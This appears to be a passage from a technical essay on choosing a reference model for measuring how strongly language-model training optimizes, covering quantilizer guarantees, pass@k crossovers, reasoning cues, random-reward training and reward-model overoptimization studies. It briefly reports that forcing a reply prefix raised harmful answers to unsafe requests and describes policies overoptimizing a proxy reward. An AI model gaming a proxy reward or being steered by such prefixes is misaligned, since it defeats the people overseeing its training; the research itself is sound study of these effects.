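A proposal to use a base model as the trusted distribution of a quantilizer rests on the same premises. If the base writes roughly as people do, most of its outputs are ordinary, and a system that samples from the best tenth of them should be more useful without becoming strange. The base then serves as both the reference for measurement and the source of the safety guarantee. When scores are continuous, the top fraction q that the quantilizer samples from determines both its KL divergence from the base and the limit on how much likelier any output can become.

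KL divergence is an average over the trained model's outputs, so it can stay small even when training makes one output much likelier. Suppose the base model writes some harmful output once in a billion answers and the trained model writes it once in a thousand. The output has become a million times likelier, but it adds only 0.02 bits to the KL divergence. A trained model can therefore be close to its base on average and still lack anything like a quantilizer's guarantee, which limits how much likelier any output can become.

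Adam Jermyn, who writes on AI safety, has doubted that the proposal gains much. One difficulty follows from the definition. If 1 in 1,000 base outputs solves a problem, a 0.1-quantilizer solves it only 1 percent of the time. Solving it every time requires q = 1/1,000, which can also make a high-scoring harmful output a thousand times likelier than under the base model, so the guarantee is weakest on the problems the base model solves least often.

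A base model also doesn't have one fixed distribution to trust. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, gave the base model Olmo-3-7B 200 unsafe requests and forced the first tokens of its replies. Harmful content appeared in 0.2 percent of the replies that began with a period, a blank line and "Okay", and in 42.4 percent of those that began with "Okay" and a comma. The same weights produce both distributions, so anyone who quantilizes this base model has to decide which one to trust.

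### Where base models overtake their trained versions

The best-known experiments with the base model as reference concern reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training teaches models to solve new problems or makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve. They compared models before and after training by pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one sample, but as k grew the base models caught up and then passed them, typically at tens or hundreds of samples.

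The comparison covered three kinds of task, and the untrained model was a pretrained base in only one of them.

| Task | Model before the reinforcement learning | Type of model | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B, 14B and 32B; Llama 3.1 8B; Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Pretrained base | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Code | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Instruct model | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
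| Code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | LiveCodeBench |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned model | MathVista, MathVision |

Yue and colleagues explain that open-source projects for code and images usually start reinforcement learning from instruction-tuned models, because applying it directly to a base model is unstable and less effective in those domains. The code and image results therefore show what reinforcement learning adds to a tuned model. The distilled 14B model is an especially odd "base", since it had learned from the outputs of a model already trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

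In mathematics the reference was a real base model. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 samples. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, two trained models called Oat-Zero and DAPO started almost 30 points ahead of their bases but eventually fell behind as the researchers sampled more answers per problem, up to 1,024. The base and trained models received the same prompts, with no worked examples to help the base.

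A separate run from Qwen2.5-7B shows the change over time. It used 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and trained with GRPO, which samples several answers per prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Model | Training problems | Held-out Omni-MATH | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
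| After 150 steps | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| After 300 steps | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| After 450 steps | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-sample accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems and by only 3 on the held-out ones, while held-out pass@256 fell by more than 4 points. Most of the later gain was thus specific to the training problems and came with a loss of coverage on the held-out ones.

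In the same data, the base model does not always win at large k. On MATH500 at 256 samples, the trained model was still ahead after 150 training steps and fell below the base only by step 300. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six trained models beat the base on MATH500 at 256 samples, scoring 96.4 to 97.4 percent against 96.2. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems, three of the six were slightly ahead. The differences are around a point in either direction, so the results at this stage of training are best read as a tie.

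The exchange rate and the crossover are easy to confuse, but the exchange rate measures the gain from training, whereas a crossover shows that training made some problems harder for the model. If training had raised the success rate on every problem, the base would never overtake the trained model. In an invented example, the base solves every problem 10 percent of the time, and training raises this to 50 percent on 95 percent of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. Seven base samples then match one trained sample, but the base doesn't overtake the trained model until both get 29 samples.

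Yue and colleagues don't report how many base samples it takes to match one trained output, but their averages put limits on the number. N samples can't succeed more than N times as often as one, and each extra sample adds less than the one before. On the held-out Omni-MATH problems after 150 steps, it therefore takes at least 3 and at most 66 base samples to match one trained output. They also report that the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1 is above 40 points for every algorithm, which they take as a sign that training is still far from using everything the base model can do.

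If the base model overtakes a trained model at large k, that isn't evidence that the trained model optimizes only mildly, though it doesn't show that the trained model maximizes either. Pass@256 assumes that the correct answer can be picked out from 256 samples, which the model may be unable to do. A model maximizing its chance of being right on each attempt would give its best guess every time, even if it was unsure which answer was correct. If that guess is right on 60 percent of problems, pass@k is 60 percent for every k, and a more varied base model will eventually overtake it. On Minerva, training made success rates near 100 percent more common, but also made rates of exactly zero more common, which fits this pattern.

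### How far the base limits the trained model

Yue and colleagues go further than the crossover and claim that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base, which sets an upper limit on it. A base model could reach correct final answers by luck, so they read the worked solutions for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base reached the right answer at least once on 25 problems that it usually failed, and 24 of them had at least one valid solution. The trained model had valid solutions for 23 of its 25. On AIME24, after they removed problems that a model could guess, the base had valid solutions for 5 of 6 hard problems and the trained model for 4 of 6. Luck explains little of the base's success in these samples, though they are small.

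The starting models also solved almost every problem that the trained models solved. The 7B base solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one block of LiveCodeBench problems, where training started from the instruct model, the instruct model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the instruct model did not solve. The trained model's answers were also about as predictable to the base model as the base's own most typical answers, but the test used only two problems, which is weak support for a claim about all reasoning paths.

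Several adjustments failed to remove the effect. Sampling the trained model at a higher temperature, until its outputs were as varied as the base's, helped a little, but the trained model still trailed the base. Drawing 32 answers per prompt during training instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly. A small KL penalty towards the original model, which might be expected to preserve variety, left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. However, a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions stayed above the base along the whole curve. There is thus less reason to treat the base as a limit when the finished model has learned from a stronger teacher.

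*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes this claim for training that follows a curriculum. Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training at larger scale would surpass the base model, and prolonged runs with periodic resets are relevant to that question. Some loss of variety may also occur before reinforcement learning, during supervised fine-tuning, and comparing the base model with a fully post-trained one can't show at which stage the loss happened.

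A finite test can't show whether a solution is absent from the base model or only very rare. As Yue and colleagues note, even random typing would produce a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. The practical question is how rare a solution can be before reinforcement learning stops finding it.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) answer that question mathematically for a simplified model in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, a sequence of L tokens with v possible tokens at each position. Training adjusts only a final linear layer, and the reward is 1 for the complete correct response and 0 for anything else. A model that guesses uniformly is right with probability v^(−L), which shrinks exponentially as L grows.

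Suppose the base gives the correct response to a prompt with probability α. If α is not too small, a version of the usual training method can raise it close to 1, and the number of reward queries (answers submitted for grading) grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the base is hardly better than uniform guessing on the prompt, the number can be exponential in L. To cover a whole set of prompts, the theory uses the base's likelihood quantile:

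Q(ε) = the largest α such that at most a fraction ε of prompts have base(correct response) ≤ α.

If the base model's success rate is below 1 in 1,000 on 5 percent of prompts and above that on the rest, Q(0.05) is 1/1,000. Reducing the error to about 5 percent then takes on the order of 1,000 reward queries, multiplied by a factor that depends on how clearly the correct next token separates from the others. Reducing it further requires progress on the 5 percent of prompts where the success rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the number of queries needed depends on how far below it is.

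Rank bits from the base therefore also indicate how many queries training needs. On a pass-or-fail task, training takes about 1/α queries, which is 2 to the power of the correct answer's rank bits. Ignoring the other factors, an answer 10 bits above the base takes about a thousand queries to find, and one 20 bits above takes about a million. A trained model that is reliably right at 40 bits above its base probably didn't get there by trial and error on that prompt alone. It may have generalized from easier prompts or learned from worked solutions.

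Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove that, in the worst case, every learner that has only the base model and a final-answer reward needs about 1/Q(ε) queries, up to the same kind of factors, so the barrier isn't specific to one algorithm. Better pretraining doesn't avoid the problem either. With too few labelled examples, no pretraining method can guarantee a better quantile than uniform guessing, and with enough examples, ordinary pretraining already reaches an error of about ε by itself.

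Feedback after every token on whether the response is correct so far removes the barrier, because the learner can search one position at a time. With 10 possible tokens and a response of 20 tokens, the worst-case number of queries falls from a multiple of 10²⁰ to a multiple of about 200. The base model then needs to give reasonable probability only to each next correct token, which is a much weaker requirement. A barrier found with final-answer rewards is therefore weak evidence about a model trained with step-by-step grading.

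In a check on real models, post-training raised the estimated likelihood quantile of Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 above that of its base over most of the range, but the estimate was zero for both models on the hardest fraction of problems. The true probability there may be very small rather than zero. The theory is also stricter than practice in that it accepts only one exact response per prompt, whereas a real grader accepts any solution that ends in the right answer.

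These results agree with the finding that reinforcement learning on final answers mostly strengthens what the base model can already do, but they don't predict the crossover. The barrier explains why a trained model may fail to improve on the hardest problems, whereas a crossover requires it to do worse on problems the base model sometimes solved.

### What mid-training puts into the base

The argument for using the base model as the reference depends on outcome-directed training starting only after the base model is finished. Mid-training makes this doubtful for recent models. It can have a much larger effect than its share of the data suggests. Olmo 3's mid-training mix is about 1.7 percent the size of its pretraining data, and only part of the mix consists of instructions and solutions.

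*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used saved checkpoints of an earlier model, OLMo-2 7B. At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, the model solved 2.5 percent of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems. After 5 billion tokens of mid-training, which added about 0.13 percent to the token total, it solved 13.5 percent. If all the problems had been equally hard, a correct answer would score 5.3 rank bits against the first checkpoint and 2.9 against the second, and six samples from the first would be needed to match one from the second. Both checkpoints come before any post-training, so a researcher could reasonably call either a base model.

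Mid-training also changes what later training can achieve, which the score doesn't show. In the same experiments, two checkpoints each solved 3.5 percent of the problems. After identical reinforcement learning with correctness rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5 percent and the best run from the other reached 55 percent. Even correct rewards produced little improvement early in pretraining, but they began to work later. The distance between a base and its trained version therefore depends on the state of the base as well as the strength of the training.

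Wang and colleagues found a direct link between mid-training data and how a base model reasons. In Olmo 3's mid-training mix, 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning traces begin with "Okay". To test whether such associations matter, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and repeated the mid-training. When forced to begin its answers with a blank line and "Chicken", the model trained on unedited data solved 2.4 percent of MATH-500, while the model trained on edited data solved 37.2 percent. The second model had learned to work through problems after "Chicken" because reasoning followed that word in its training data.

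The experiment shows that mid-training can create such a trigger, but not that the ability to reason comes only from mid-training, since the original "Okay" opening improved accuracy even before that phase. If the models that wrote the traces were trained with reinforcement learning, or the developers kept only traces with correct answers, the traces could also indirectly pass the effects of outcome-directed training to the base model, as filtered answers do for an SFT model.

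Where developers release a checkpoint from the end of pretraining, using it as the reference avoids part of this problem. However, the measured optimization strength then also includes what the finished model learned from the mid-training mix, such as the question-and-answer format.

### How the first words change the base

Wang and colleagues looked for short openings that improve a base model's answers when the model has to continue from them. For each of the 20 most likely openings of up to two tokens, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 training problems. They then selected the opening whose answers agreed with one another most often, without using the correct answers. The selected opening was a period followed by a blank line and "Okay" for Olmo-3-7B, and "Alright" followed by a comma for Qwen3-14B.

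The table shows pass@1, in percent, for each base model without its cue, with its cue, and after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

| Benchmark | Olmo-3-7B base | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B base | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | about 87 |
| GSM8K | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| AMC 23 | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
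| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.7 | 36.5 | 41.6 | 34.3 | 51.4 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

For Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning adds almost nothing in mathematics beyond what the cue gives. On AIME 2024, one output of the trained model is worth between 3 and 10 samples from the plain base, by the same limits as before, because the base's pass@16 is 37.9 percent. It is worth only one sample from the cued base. The two comparisons use the same trained model and the same reference weights, and differ only in two tokens at the start of the reference's answers.

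The results for Olmo-3-7B are more mixed. The cue matches or beats reinforcement learning on MATH-500, GSM8K and code, but the trained model stays ahead on the four competition sets, by about 12 points on AIME 2024 and by less on the others. These sets are small and the results vary by several points between rounds of sampling, but the direction is consistent. Some of the measured gain therefore remains after the cue.

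Given identical preceding text, the next-token probabilities of the base and trained models diverged most at the first two tokens, where the cue acts, and only slightly afterwards. Training raised the probability of the chosen opening from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo-3-7B and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen3-14B. These shifts alone imply a KL divergence from the base of at least 1.0 and 1.7 bits, respectively. The later tokens may still add a good deal to the total, since small differences accumulate and an answer can run to thousands of tokens.

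Swapping the openings gives stronger evidence than the divergence does. On MATH-500, one version of Olmo-3-7B wrote the opening of each answer and another continued it. The base model scored 77.7 percent when it continued the trained model's opening, compared with 75.1 percent for the trained model alone. The trained model scored only 43.7 percent when it continued the base model's opening, close to the 41.7 percent the base model scored alone. Most of the improvement on this benchmark therefore came from how the answer began. A small edit to the base model's weights that made the cue more likely gave similar gains.

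The cue's advantage does not seem to come only from making answers longer, which gives the model more room to compute. The cue raised mean length from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens, but it kept its advantage when the researchers cut off all answers at the same length. Some other openings produced about twice as many tokens as the cue and still scored below the plain base model.

Pass@k results depend on the opening too. On AIME 2024, pass@16 for Qwen3-14B was 37.9 percent for the plain base, 57.5 for the trained model and 61.5 for the cued base, each with an uncertainty of 7 or 8 points. The cued base does at least as well as the trained model, although a comparison with the plain base alone would suggest that training greatly widened the set of problems the model can solve. Yue and colleagues gave their base models neither cues nor worked examples, and those models still overtook their trained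 versions. With a better opening, some of those crossovers might have come at a smaller k.

The tested model is sensitive to the prompt as well. A version of Olmo-3-32B trained with reinforcement learning solved 89.7 percent of MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, but 54.3 percent with another ordinary prompt that asks for the answer in a box. The base model solved 69.8 and 46.0 percent on the same two prompts, respectively, so the measured gain is about 20 points with the first and 8 with the second. When a cue was added to the second prompt, the trained model reached 92.4 percent and the base model 91.5, a gain of 0.9 points.

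A given base model may have no such cue. Wang and colleagues found none for Llama-3.1-8B, which mostly failed to give a readable answer under the main prompt. It reached 18.7 percent with four worked examples, and every cue they tried lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had extra pretraining on mathematical text, wrote out solutions without a cue and gained at most 3 points from one. The study's analysis of reinforcement learning also focuses on models trained directly from the base. Training in several stages may teach abilities that no cue can bring out. On MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct solved 92.1 percent without a cue, compared with 77.9 percent for the cued base, though the prompts differed.

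Forcing a cue changes the policy. If the base uses an opening 4 percent of the time, making it certain moves the model at least 4.6 bits from the plain base without any training. A researcher who reports only that a finished model is 5 bits from its base, or 15 points more accurate, has not ruled out that a two-token prefix would have had the same effect. Measuring against both the plain and the cued base shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference. The search for a cue should not use correct answers, and this one didn't, because choosing a cue by its score would put some optimization for that score into the reference.

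### Gains from random rewards

Cues raise a base model's accuracy without training, and training with random rewards can also raise it. Shao and colleagues reported in 2026 that some language models improve at reasoning even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. When a coin toss decides each reward, every answer has the same expected reward, so no policy can do better than any other. A model that becomes more accurate under such training can't have improved by learning which answers earn more reward.

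Mao and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2 7B with newly generated arithmetic problems, so the model was unlikely to have memorized the answers. They had the last checkpoint of pretraining and a checkpoint 5 billion tokens into mid-training each write a set of answers. They then trained each checkpoint on each set, with identical coin-toss rewards and 16 runs per combination.

| Source of answers | Model trained on them | Accuracy before | Mean gain (points) | Best run |
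|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 | 80.0% |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 | 14.0% |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more from either set of answers. Both checkpoints saw the same answers and rewards, so the difference must come from the model being trained. The result counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation that more accurate models benefit because fewer wrong answers are rewarded by chance, since the number of such answers was the same for both checkpoints. That number may still help explain why the two sets of answers had different effects.

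The 80 percent figure comes from the best of 16 runs, and the mean gain in that group was only 4.5 points. Choosing the best run after measuring accuracy is itself best-of-16 selection, applied by the experimenters to whole models. The mean gain measures the average effect of random-reward training, while the best run shows that the checkpoint could reach high accuracy without rewards based on accuracy.

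A second experiment replaced the arithmetic questions with random tokens, so that no question had a correct answer. Training started from a checkpoint 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which had 20.5 percent accuracy on real problems. When the prompt kept its instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, the best of 32 random-reward runs reached 68.5 percent. Without the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. Mao and colleagues propose that the instruction brings out mathematical behaviour that the model has but doesn't use reliably, and that some random updates happen to strengthen it. That would fit the cue results, though nobody in this experiment checked whether the successful runs changed mainly the opening words.

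When a model is trained on random rewards, its measured optimization strength relative to the base model depends on the score. If the score is the training reward, the trained model shows no gain, since all outputs have the same expected reward. If the score is correctness, the trained model may be many bits above the base. A gain in correctness over the base therefore doesn't show that the training reward favored correct answers. Random-reward runs from the same base, with the same prompts and number of steps, would provide a control. The mean gain in those runs estimates how much improvement to expect without any information from the reward, and only a gain beyond it is evidence that the reward guided the training.

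## The instruct model as the reference

The cue experiments showed that much of a finished model's gain over its base can come from how its answers begin. Using the instruct model as the reference removes most of that part of the gain, because both models already answer questions, format their answers as expected and stop when the answer is complete. The comparison leaves out changes that only made the model usable, so more of the remaining gain should reflect the quality of the answers.

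The two models can also receive each prompt through the same chat template, the fixed markup that separates a user's message from the reply. By contrast, when Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026) compared the OLMo-2 7B base model with its three later stages in *I've Seen How This Goes*, they gave the base model bare prompts and the others chat templates. Each difference from the base therefore mixes a change of weights with a change of prompt. Their measure also depends on answer length, so they cut all the answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest one, then dropped 111 of 300 prompts because fewer than 50 bytes were left. The base model's very short answers caused most of the losses on one set of prompts, and the SFT model's caused most of them on the other, which includes short-answer questions.

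Sampling settings can also affect a base model more than an instruct model. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) tested Llama-3-70B and its instruct version on the science and engineering questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with five worked examples in the prompt. At a temperature of 0.6, with the least likely tokens cut off, the base model scored 78.0 percent and the instruct model 78.5. At temperature 1 with no cut-off, the base model fell to 63.5 percent and the instruct model to 75.9. The gap grew from 0.5 to 12.4 points, although neither model's weights changed. The 8B instruct model fell more than the 70B one, from 63.0 to 50.5 percent, but its base model fell further, from 54.0 to 37.0.

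When the finished model writes a long chain of reasoning and the instruct model answers directly, their formats match less well, and much of the KL divergence may come from this difference, as it can with a base model. For a reasoning model, a better reference is an instruct model that also reasons before it answers, in a similar layout.

### The optimization that the comparison leaves out

Developers have already optimized an instruct model, so a comparison that uses it as the reference leaves out that earlier optimization. The amount left out depends on how they made the model.

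An instruct model used as the reference leaves the least optimization out of the measurement when it was fine-tuned only on answers that people wrote. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) started from pretrained GPT-3 models fine-tuned for two passes over demonstrations that people had written for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. Such a model imitates purposeful text, but it has had no reward training, so the measurement includes all the effects of later reward training.

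An SFT model can also be trained on the outputs of a model that has been through reinforcement learning, and using it as the reference then leaves out some of the effects of reinforcement learning. Yang compared the branching factor of one such model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with those of other 8B Llama models. The branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens, calculated as the exponential of the average entropy per token. It is 1 if a model is certain of every token and 2 if it always splits its probability evenly between two tokens.

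On the MMLU questions, the branching factor was 1.35 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, 1.31 for its instruct version and 1.23 for the distilled model. Learning from another model's outputs can therefore leave a model more concentrated than a standard instruct model. In a separate test at equal lengths, the distilled models also had lower branching factors than instruct models that answer directly. The equal lengths matter because distilled models write long answers, and branching factors tend to fall as an answer gets longer.

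A released instruct model may already have had preference training and reinforcement learning, as Olmo 3 Instruct has. Another round of reinforcement learning can then look weak because earlier rounds have already gained most of the available reward. In a hypothetical example, a final model solves a problem 90 percent of the time, and three instruct models solve it less often.

| Instruct model used as the reference | Its success rate | Rank bits of a correct answer | Exchange rate |
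|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 20% | 2.3 | 11 |
| SFT on an RL-trained model's answers | 60% | 0.7 | 3 |
| SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning | 80% | 0.3 | 2 |

A reported gain over an instruct model therefore means little without that model's training history.

### How the SFT model became the usual reference

Research on RLHF came to measure KL divergence from the SFT model because reinforcement learning started there. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues used human feedback to train models that summarize text, and their paper gave the formula for the divergence of best-of-N from the model it samples. In 2022, the InstructGPT paper applied human feedback to following general instructions, starting from an SFT model. In the same year, Bai and colleagues treated the divergence from the initial policy as a squared distance. In their runs, reward grew roughly in proportion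 to the square root of the divergence.

Gao and colleagues used the InstructGPT setting, took the SFT model as the initial policy and plotted reward against the square root of the KL divergence from it. The SFT model was a natural reference for them because they were studying the effects of optimizing against a reward model, and that optimization began with the SFT model. It is a less natural reference for measuring how strongly a finished model has been optimized overall.

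### Reward curves measured from the SFT model

A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, so optimizing hard against it can eventually make the real results worse. Measuring this with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy, using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. In most experiments the policy had 1.2 billion parameters, and the reinforcement learning had no explicit KL penalty.

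The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the SFT model, two curves fit the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d).

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size and training data of the proxy. Roughly, α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the gains erode. The gold score peaks where the slope is zero, at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold very close to the SFT model, where its slope would be infinite.

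The researchers chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data with up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats from the SFT model. The curve then correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats away.

Both curves start at zero because the researchers shifted every reward scale so that the SFT model's average was 0. If supervised fine-tuning had raised the gold score far above that of the GPT-3 base, the curves wouldn't show it. The fitted constants also wouldn't hold if divergence were measured from the base model. Suppose the SFT model is 4 nats from its base and the later training changes unrelated features, so that the divergences add. A run that goes from 0 to 5 nats from the SFT model then goes from 4 to 9 nats from the base. On the square-root scale, the same change in reward happens over a distance of 2.24 when measured from the SFT model, but only 1 when measured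 from the base.

The paper's experiments with two policy sizes suggest that there may be a similar effect on the gain in reward. The 6-billion-parameter policy performed better overall than the 1.2-billion-parameter policy but gained less from its SFT start to its peak. The two policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger policy's smaller gain therefore doesn't show that its reinforcement learning was weaker, because a better policy has less to gain.

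#### Why the KL values are not comparable

Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization in best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence to produce the same rise in gold score and the same later fall. Best-of-N stays close to the SFT model, and its divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of N. Each reinforcement learning step starts from the result of the last, and without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A small, targeted change, by contrast, can alter behaviour a great deal.

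The two methods looked more alike when the researchers measured optimization by the proxy score itself, but some differences remained. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, but its gold score reached a higher peak. The result is still a reason to prefer score-based measures such as rank bits to KL divergence when comparing different methods.

The choice of reference also affects how one divides credit between training stages. Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning are different methods, so one can't tell from their KL divergences which stage optimized most. If the SFT model is 20 nats from the base and the final model is 10 nats from the SFT model, the final stage may still have done most of the optimizing for reward. For a single method with everything else fixed, however, KL divergence gave clean, predictable trends.

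The reference may also affect how much of a gain in the proxy score carries over to the gold score. In the simplest case the paper analyses, the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each point of proxy gain then brings V/(V + W) points of gold gain on average, where V is the variance of the gold score and W the variance of the noise. For best-of-N, V is the variance among the reference's own answers. If instruction tuning halved the standard deviation of the gold score but left the noise unchanged, the share could fall from a half to a fifth. This simple case can't explain every result, because it predicts that the gold score never falls.

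#### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later extended the reinforcement-learning curve to DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences between the model's answers and those in the dataset as a stand-in for the gold score. The same formula fitted the results, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between divergence and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse. Models with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, so these features may account for much of the small difference between such a model and its reference.

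Beirami and colleagues' correction to the best-of-N formula also applies here, so the divergences that Gao and colleagues calculated for best-of-N are strictly upper bounds. At 60,000 samples, Beirami's result guarantees an error below 0.01 nats only if no answer has a probability above about 1 in 700 billion. Neither result makes KL divergence comparable across methods.

### How much the instruct stage already changes

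The OLMo-2 models have public checkpoints after each training stage, so one can directly measure how much an instruct reference leaves out. Yang measured this using the branching factor on a story-writing task. In the 7B model, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) cut the branching factor by 42.3 percent and preference tuning cut it by 20.5 percent. In the 13B model, SFT cut it by 14.9 percent and preference tuning by 25.6 percent. Even within one model family, an SFT reference would therefore leave out the larger change in the 7B model but the smaller change in the 13B model.

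The percentages understate the change in the number of possible texts, because the reduction in branching factor compounds with each token. A cut of 42.3 percent removes about 0.8 bits of entropy per token, or roughly 80 bits over a passage of 100 tokens. This drop in entropy isn't a KL divergence from the base, because a model could keep the same branching factor while moving all its probability to different stories, which would make the divergence large.

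In a second set of models, from the open projects RLHFlow and OpenRLHF, the branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It then fell to 2.17 with DPO, or 2.19 with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The DPO model's branching factor is 46 percent below the base model's but only 8 percent below the SFT model's. A version of DPO that repeatedly collects preferences on the model's latest outputs narrowed the model less.

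Some of the narrowing in supervised fine-tuning probably comes from the choice of opening words. In another of Yang's experiments, the Llama-3-70B base model generated most of each answer, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied a single word wherever the base model's prediction was uncertain. Most of these words came early, and a short opening in the instruct model's style was enough to lower the base model's branching factor quickly. This fits the cue results and supports using an instruct model as the reference, since part of what that choice leaves out of the measurement is a change of style.

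#### Four stages of OLMo-2 7B

The June 2026 study by Khoriaty and colleagues used another measure of diversity. A separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads ten answers to the same prompt in sequence. If the earlier answers make the last one easy to predict, the answers are alike and the score is low. The score also includes a factor for coherence, so random text doesn't count as diverse. The table gives the average score for each stage on general instructions from AlpacaEval and on prompts from NoveltyBench, a test of varied output.

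| Stage of OLMo-2 7B | AlpacaEval | NoveltyBench |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| After SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| After DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The researchers preregistered three hypotheses: the base model would be more diverse than the SFT model, the base model would be more diverse than the final model, and the SFT model would be more diverse than the DPO model. They report that all three held on both sets of prompts. The results clearly support the first two on both sets, but clearly support the third only on NoveltyBench.

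The paper's table gives a p-value of 1.0 for the second hypothesis on AlpacaEval, which would mean no support. This is probably a misprint, because the average difference in that row is 0.675 standard deviations across 150 prompts, which is hard to reconcile with such a high p-value. When the answers were kept at full length, all three hypotheses also passed on both sets, with p-values below 10⁻¹³.

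On AlpacaEval, the final model's diversity is 42 percent lower than the base model's, 15 percent lower than the SFT model's and 2 percent lower than the DPO model's. Only the first figure includes the effect of switching from bare prompts to chat templates. The 2 percent figure is weak evidence of how strongly the final stage optimized for its own reward, since most of these prompts have no answer that a program could check.

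#### Lost diversity and goal pursuit

A loss of diversity alone is not evidence that a model pursues a goal. A model trained only to imitate text in one style will also write less varied text. Lowering the sampling temperature also reduces diversity, without any training. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has no diversity and scores zero rank bits for correctness.

Yang found that the branching factor usually falls over the course of an answer, in base models as well as tuned ones, and even when the prompt is a string of random characters. When random tokens replaced the start of a model's own output, the branching factor jumped and then fell again as the model continued. Tuning lowered the branching factor and made its early fall steeper.

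A maximizer could also keep a lot of diversity. If 20 stories tie for the highest score, it can choose among them at random without lowering its score. On a question with one correct answer, a low branching factor may only mean that the model gives that answer most of the probability. To connect lost diversity with optimization, one has to show that the outputs that became more common also score better, and the branching factor can't show this because it doesn't measure scores.

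### A crossover measured from an instruct model

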